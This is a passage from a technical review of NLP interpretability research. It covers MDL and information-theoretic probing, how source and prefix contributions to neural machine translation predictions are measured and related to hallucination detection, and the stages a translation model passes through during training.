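Within weeks of the probing post, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued for almost the opposite approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They said that to estimate how much information representations contain about a property, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. They also questioned control tasks, arguing that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that a simple lookup table is the best possible solution to such a task.

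Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has an awkward consequence. Processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so BERT's vectors can contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does. In their experiments, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about an English word's part of speech, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left 0.39. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector also identifies the word, but the probes had only limited data to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information, and cited Voita and Titov. Description length is one such definition, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and Rudzicz later showed, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic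 probes* (2020), that control tasks and Pimentel's baseline are equivalent, apart from irrelevant terms.

A more damaging criticism of MDL is that its ranking of representations can depend on the amount of data. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) reran the part-of-speech test on ELMo with Voita's probe settings. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples (885, against 1,009 for layer 1), but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838 examples (52,649, against 92,403 for layer 0). On a small dataset, MDL can therefore rank a representation that a probe learns from quickly above one that leads to better predictions with more data.

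Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε in advance and counting only the cost above it:

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. Once a probe reaches the target, more data no longer changes the result. If it never does, the method reports only a lower bound, as it did for every layer with 461 examples. Their large test agrees with Voita's ranking of ELMo's layers, so the criticism matters most for small datasets. Her smallest had 6,851 training examples, and there her two codes already disagreed about which trained layer was better.

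*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) is closer to Voita's work. Immer and colleagues score each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability the pair gives to the labels when averaged over all the weights the probe might have. Like description length, this penalises needless complexity, and the length of the variational code is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the evidence. The main difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the best kind of probe for each representation, linear or neural, whereas Voita prunes a single design. In 28 tasks, random representations never beat trained ones, but fastText sometimes beat BERT. They warn that results from a single probe design may mislead. This is a reason to be careful with Voita's claim that her method needs no search for settings, since her ten settings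 varied only the size and depth of one kind of network.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* measures what a layer adds to the word itself. Hewitt imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's usual one. A probe on this representation alone would do badly, although the representation contains the hard part of the task. He therefore trains one probe on the word's context-free vector and another on both vectors, and measures the improvement. For parts of speech in ELMo, this cut the gap between layers 1 and 2 roughly in half. Some of layer 1's advantage in Voita's results may therefore come from preserving the word's identity better, which would also explain why the random labels take fewer bits to encode there than at layer 2.

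Researchers still use and cite MDL probing. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both explain the two codes and credit Voita and Titov with applying them to probes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) cites their paper alongside Whitney's.

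*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code outside language, to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It keeps control tasks as a check, since a good probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. It also points out that a short code shows that information is easy to extract, not that the model uses it. This limit applies to every probe, including Voita's. Hewitt accepts it because other systems may reuse the representations in ways that the original model does not. The Chronos study looks for causal evidence with LEACE, which changes the representations so that no linear probe can recover the property.

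## The posts on what drives a translation and how training proceeds

"Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions" (October 2020) is about how much the source and the prefix each influence a translation model's choice of the next token. In statistical machine translation, separate components used the source to make the translation accurate and the prefix to make it fluent. A neural model has to learn to use both at once, and nobody sets the balance between them.

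If the balance is wrong, the model may hallucinate, which in translation means producing fluent text unrelated to the source. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) describes a German–English model, trained on medical texts, that translated a sentence meaning "So hearken not to those who deny" as "Do not drive or use machines". The usual hypothesis is that a hallucinating model ignores the source and continues its own text, as a language model would. In "Neural Machine Translation Inside Out", the 2021 talk that retells the post, Voita calls the evidence for this anecdotal. It consisted of a few attention maps in which most of the weight fell on the end marker or punctuation, and researchers had found different patterns even for the same model.

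### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

To measure the balance, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted LRP, which Voita had already used to rank attention heads. This time they carried the relevance all the way back to the input tokens. At every decoder layer, some of it crosses into the encoder and continues down to the source tokens. The rest ends up at the prefix tokens. Since LRP keeps the total constant, the researchers can set it to 1 and read each token's relevance as its share of the prediction:

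R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

For the first token of a translation, the source share is always 1 because the prefix is still empty. For a later token, suppose that a model has generated "Der alte" and now adds "Hund", with these invented shares:

| | The | old | dog | sleeps | End marker | Der | alte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The source share is 0.80 and the prefix share 0.20. Voita and her co-authors also calculate the entropy of the source shares,

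−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is a token's share divided by the source total. Here "dog" has 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, which gives an entropy of 1.1 bits. If all five source tokens had equal shares of 0.16, the source share would still be 0.80, but the entropy would be 2.3 bits. Low entropy means that the model relies on a few source tokens, though they need not be the right ones.

The shares depend partly on Voita and colleagues' choice to count only positive contributions in LRP. They also tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but the resulting patterns did not look reasonable to them. In the talk, Voita says she is mainly interested in how the shares change, not in their absolute values.

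The team trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the results over 1,000 test pairs of the same length, typically 20 source and 23 target tokens. The source share fell as the translation grew. Voita attributes this to the longer prefix, which makes it clearer which source tokens to use next but also gives the model more text that the next token must agree with. The end marker was the most influential source token over a whole translation. Models trained on more data relied more on the source, and their source shares were more focused.

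### Random prefixes and exposure bias

To imitate hallucination, Voita and colleagues gave the model a source sentence and the beginning of an unrelated translation. Earlier research suggested that the model might ignore the source, as translation models sometimes did, or recover and produce reasonable text, as language models had after a nonsensical beginning. In this experiment, the source share dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was a single token. The entropy of the source contributions was high and roughly constant, so the model was not focusing on particular source tokens either. Voita concludes that the model tends to start hallucinating and cannot recover.

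Using the model's own translations as prefixes had the opposite effect. The model relied more on the source than it did with human translations, which tend to have rarer words and more complicated word order.

Exposure bias might explain why a bad prefix does so much damage. In training, a model sees only correct prefixes, so it has no reason to distrust them. In use, it sees its own prefixes, including any mistakes. Wang and Sennrich compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, in which the model generates several candidate translations of each source sentence and learns to minimise

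Σ P(candidate) · Δ(candidate, reference)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a candidate and Δ measures how far the candidate is from the reference. Because the model learns from its own output, this method avoids exposure bias. Annotators found hallucinations in 33% of the ordinary model's translations of non-medical texts, and in 26% after minimum risk training. On medical texts, the ordinary model hallucinated in only 1% of cases.

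Voita and colleagues measured whether the ordinary model relied too much on the prefix, which Wang and Sennrich had not done. They also tested a simpler remedy, word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. On the target side, this exposes the model to some faulty prefixes. When they tested the models with random prefixes, minimum risk training led to the highest source share and the lowest entropy, and target-side word dropout led to the second-highest source share. Source-side word dropout lowered the source share, as one would expect if a model learns to rely less on whichever input contains errors.

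Voita concludes that exposure bias makes a model depend too much on the prefix, and therefore more likely to hallucinate. The experiment supports the claim about the prefix, but the claim about hallucination rests on the assumption that a model given a random prefix behaves like one that hallucinates on its own. Two later studies examined that assumption.

### Tests on other hallucinations

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used the same version of LRP on an English–Chinese model, but did not change the prefix. They slightly altered 50,000 English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words or inserting a random token at the start. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the model had translated the original sentence well but produced something almost entirely different for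 the altered one. This gave them 2,200 hallucinations, each with a normal translation for comparison.

The source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The results also did not support the old suspicion about the end marker, which made up 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

The pattern within the source did differ. A hallucinating model relied on the same few source tokens throughout the translation, mostly ones near the start of the sentence. In a normal translation of "The old dog sleeps", the most influential source token would change from "old" to "dog" to "sleeps", while in a hallucination it might remain "The".

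Xu and colleagues then trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters to recognise these patterns. They tested it on 408 English–Chinese and 423 German–English translations of undamaged text, which bilingual annotators had labelled. Its AUC was 96.5 for the first pair and 91.4 for the second. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random acceptable translation, so guessing gives 50. Without the information on how little the source shares changed from step to step, the AUC fell to 80.0 and 76.6. The detector did not use the source-prefix balance, so Xu's team tested that balance only on damaged sentences.

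In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested the balance on natural hallucinations, acknowledging that Voita's earlier study had looked only at highly artificial ones. Their data came from a German–English model's translations of 1.8 million sentences. Other researchers had used ten methods to pick out 3,415 suspicious translations, and professional annotators judged 323 of these to be hallucinations.

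Dale and colleagues replaced LRP with ALTI+, a method that needs less computation, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. ALTI+ treats each layer's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all the tokens of a translation and flagged translations with a low average. They compared this detector with the log-probability the model gives its own translation, which was the best earlier detector on these data, and with LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages.

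| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | All hallucinations: precision (%) | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

Each detector was set to catch 90% of the hallucinations of a given kind, and its precision is the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations of that kind. For fully detached hallucinations, in which nothing in the output comes from the source, the source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability and nearly as good as LaBSE. For all hallucinations taken together, it was no better than log-probability. Dale's team attributes this to the averaging, because a translation that is only partly unrelated to the source can still have a normal average.

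The source share also helped repair translations. The team had the model generate ten alternative translations for each of 200 sentences and chose the one with the highest source share. According to human annotators, this reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with COMET-QE, a model trained to judge translation quality.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different language pairs and attribution methods, and neither team tried both methods on the same translations. The hallucinations may also have had different causes. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that traced hallucinations from damaged sources to memorised training examples, and those from intact sources to noise in the training data. Together, the results suggest that a low source share is a good indicator of the most severe natural hallucinations, but that a model can also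 hallucinate without one.

Voita's finding about the amount of training data has held up better. Ferrando, Gállego and their co-authors found that the source contributed little when a multilingual model translated from English into a language with few training examples. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that models rely less on the source for such languages, and that M2M models hallucinated in more than 10% of cases on average. The two results are not independent, though, because the 2023 study used ALTI+ as one of its detectors.

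A detector that needs no outside model would be particularly useful for these languages. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) tested several detectors on Sinhala–English translations, including some with synthetic errors. LaBSE had an AUC of 88.2, hardly better than log-probability at 88.0, while a detector trained for the task reached 97.2.

Researchers now also split the predictions of large language models in similar ways. *TPA* (2025) covers models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the documents, the model's earlier output and the feed-forward blocks. According to the paper, a source's share means little unless you know the token, because a large contribution from the feed-forward blocks may be normal for a function word but suspicious for a name. Averaging over a whole translation, as Dale's team did,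 hides such differences.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) comes close to repeating the random-prefix experiment. In five language models, a short irrelevant text before a query strengthened a wrong answer. The irrelevant text itself accounted for 32% to 94% of the added support for that answer, depending on the model. Support for the correct answer also fell, mainly because the models used the rest of the input differently. Voita's measure cannot separate these two effects because her shares always sum to 1, so the source share falls whether the prefix contributes more or the source contributes less.

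### The stages of training

In "Inside Out", Voita presents the move from SMT to NMT as a reversal of roles. People specified which skills and features an SMT model needed, but an NMT model learns to translate from examples, and people are left "confused, surprised, and asking 'How?'". "NMT Training Process through the Lens of SMT" (September 2021) examines the order in which a network learns three skills that SMT engineers built as separate components: producing fluent text, translating words and putting them in the right order.

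Voita and her co-authors had already measured the source shares during training. The average share first fell, then rose, and then hardly changed, so Voita had a reason to look for stages. She had guessed that the network learns simple patterns, such as word-by-word translation, when the entropy of the source share falls, and more complicated ones when the share and its entropy rise. She could not confirm this from the shares alone, so in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) examined the translations that models produced at different points in training. They used 5.8 million sentence pairs for English–German and 2.5 million for English–Russian, and kept a third of each dataset for analysis.

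They measured fluency with simple language models that predict each token from the one to four tokens before it. A translation scores highly if it consists of common sequences, whether or not they relate to the source. They measured translation quality with BLEU and the percentage of times the translation model ranked the correct next token first.

The third measure, monotonicity, is high when a translation keeps the word order of the source. One way to calculate it is to count the swaps of neighbouring words needed to turn one order into the other, and divide by the largest possible number. The result is a distance, which is 0 for a word-by-word translation. In an invented example, "He has seen the dog" becomes "Er hat den Hund gesehen" in German, where "seen" moves past two words to the end. That takes two swaps out of a possible ten, so the distance is 0.2.

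Voita illustrates the start of training with the English sentence "six months of construction works, that's brutal". The model's first German output repeats the most frequent token. It then produces a frequent pair, a frequent triple and combinations of common phrases. Words related to the source appear only after that, and a reasonable translation comes later still. For its first 500 training steps, the English–Russian model produced only the ten most frequent tokens. Its fluency scores soon rose far above those of human translations because it was stringing together very common phrases.

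Quality then improved quickly, and BLEU was already good after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training. The translations at this point mostly kept the English word order, which caused some omissions. For example, Russian cannot keep the English order of "axis configuration", and the model left out "configuration".

BLEU rose by only 0.4 between 40,000 and 80,000 training steps, but the word order kept moving away from the English. This shift continued even after BLEU levelled off, much as consistency between sentences kept changing in Voita's 2019 study. She describes the later word order as more natural, but supports this with a couple of examples, not with readers' judgements.

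The stages match the changes in source share, although their boundaries are less exact:

| Stage | Source share | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Falls | Common tokens, then common phrases, with little relation to the source |
| Word-by-word translation | Rises quickly | Rapid gains in quality, with word order close to the source |
| Refinement | Changes little | Almost no change in BLEU, but more complicated word order |

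Her guess about the first stage was therefore only half right. The network did learn simple patterns first, but of the target language, and it learned word-by-word translation in the second stage. Voita and colleagues found the same sequence of stages in an LSTM, an older type of network, and in a Transformer that had no encoder and translated by continuing a text. Both models followed the source word order more closely than the standard model did.

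Voita also found a practical use for the long final stage. A non-autoregressive model generates all the tokens of a translation at once, so it cannot adjust one token to fit another. Such models learn better from simple, regular translations than from human ones, so engineers train them on the output of an ordinary model, called the teacher. The teacher is usually fully trained, but for English–German, Voita and colleagues replaced a teacher trained for 200,000 steps with the same model at 40,000 steps. The earlier version's BLEU score was only slightly lower, and its translations had much simpler word order. This change alone improved the non-autoregressive model by 1.1 BLEU. They tried this only with a basic "vanilla" model and present it as an illustration of what the analysis can do.

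Recent work on language models supports the account of the first stage. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Two non-Transformer designs followed the same path. The progression from single tokens to phrases in Voita's German example thus seems to be a feature of learning to predict text in general, not just of translation.

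The second stage has a partial parallel in models that learn to translate without being deliberately trained to. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with no parallel texts beyond those that happened to be in the data. They saved it 200 times during training and tested it on translating single words. After 9.5 billion tokens, it scored above 90% on tests of subject-verb agreement in six languages, but it did not translate words that shared no tokens with their translations until around 11 billion.

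In between, it mostly copied. At the peak, 56% of its answers repeated either the word it had to translate or a word from the examples in the prompt. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word, as when it translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable". Voita's stages include no copying stage, perhaps because her models trained on pairs of translated sentences, where copying rarely gives the right answer. Körner and colleagues describe her study as similar in spirit and make the same distinction between the two kinds of training. They tested only single words, so their results cannot confirm or contradict her third stage, the slow change in word order.
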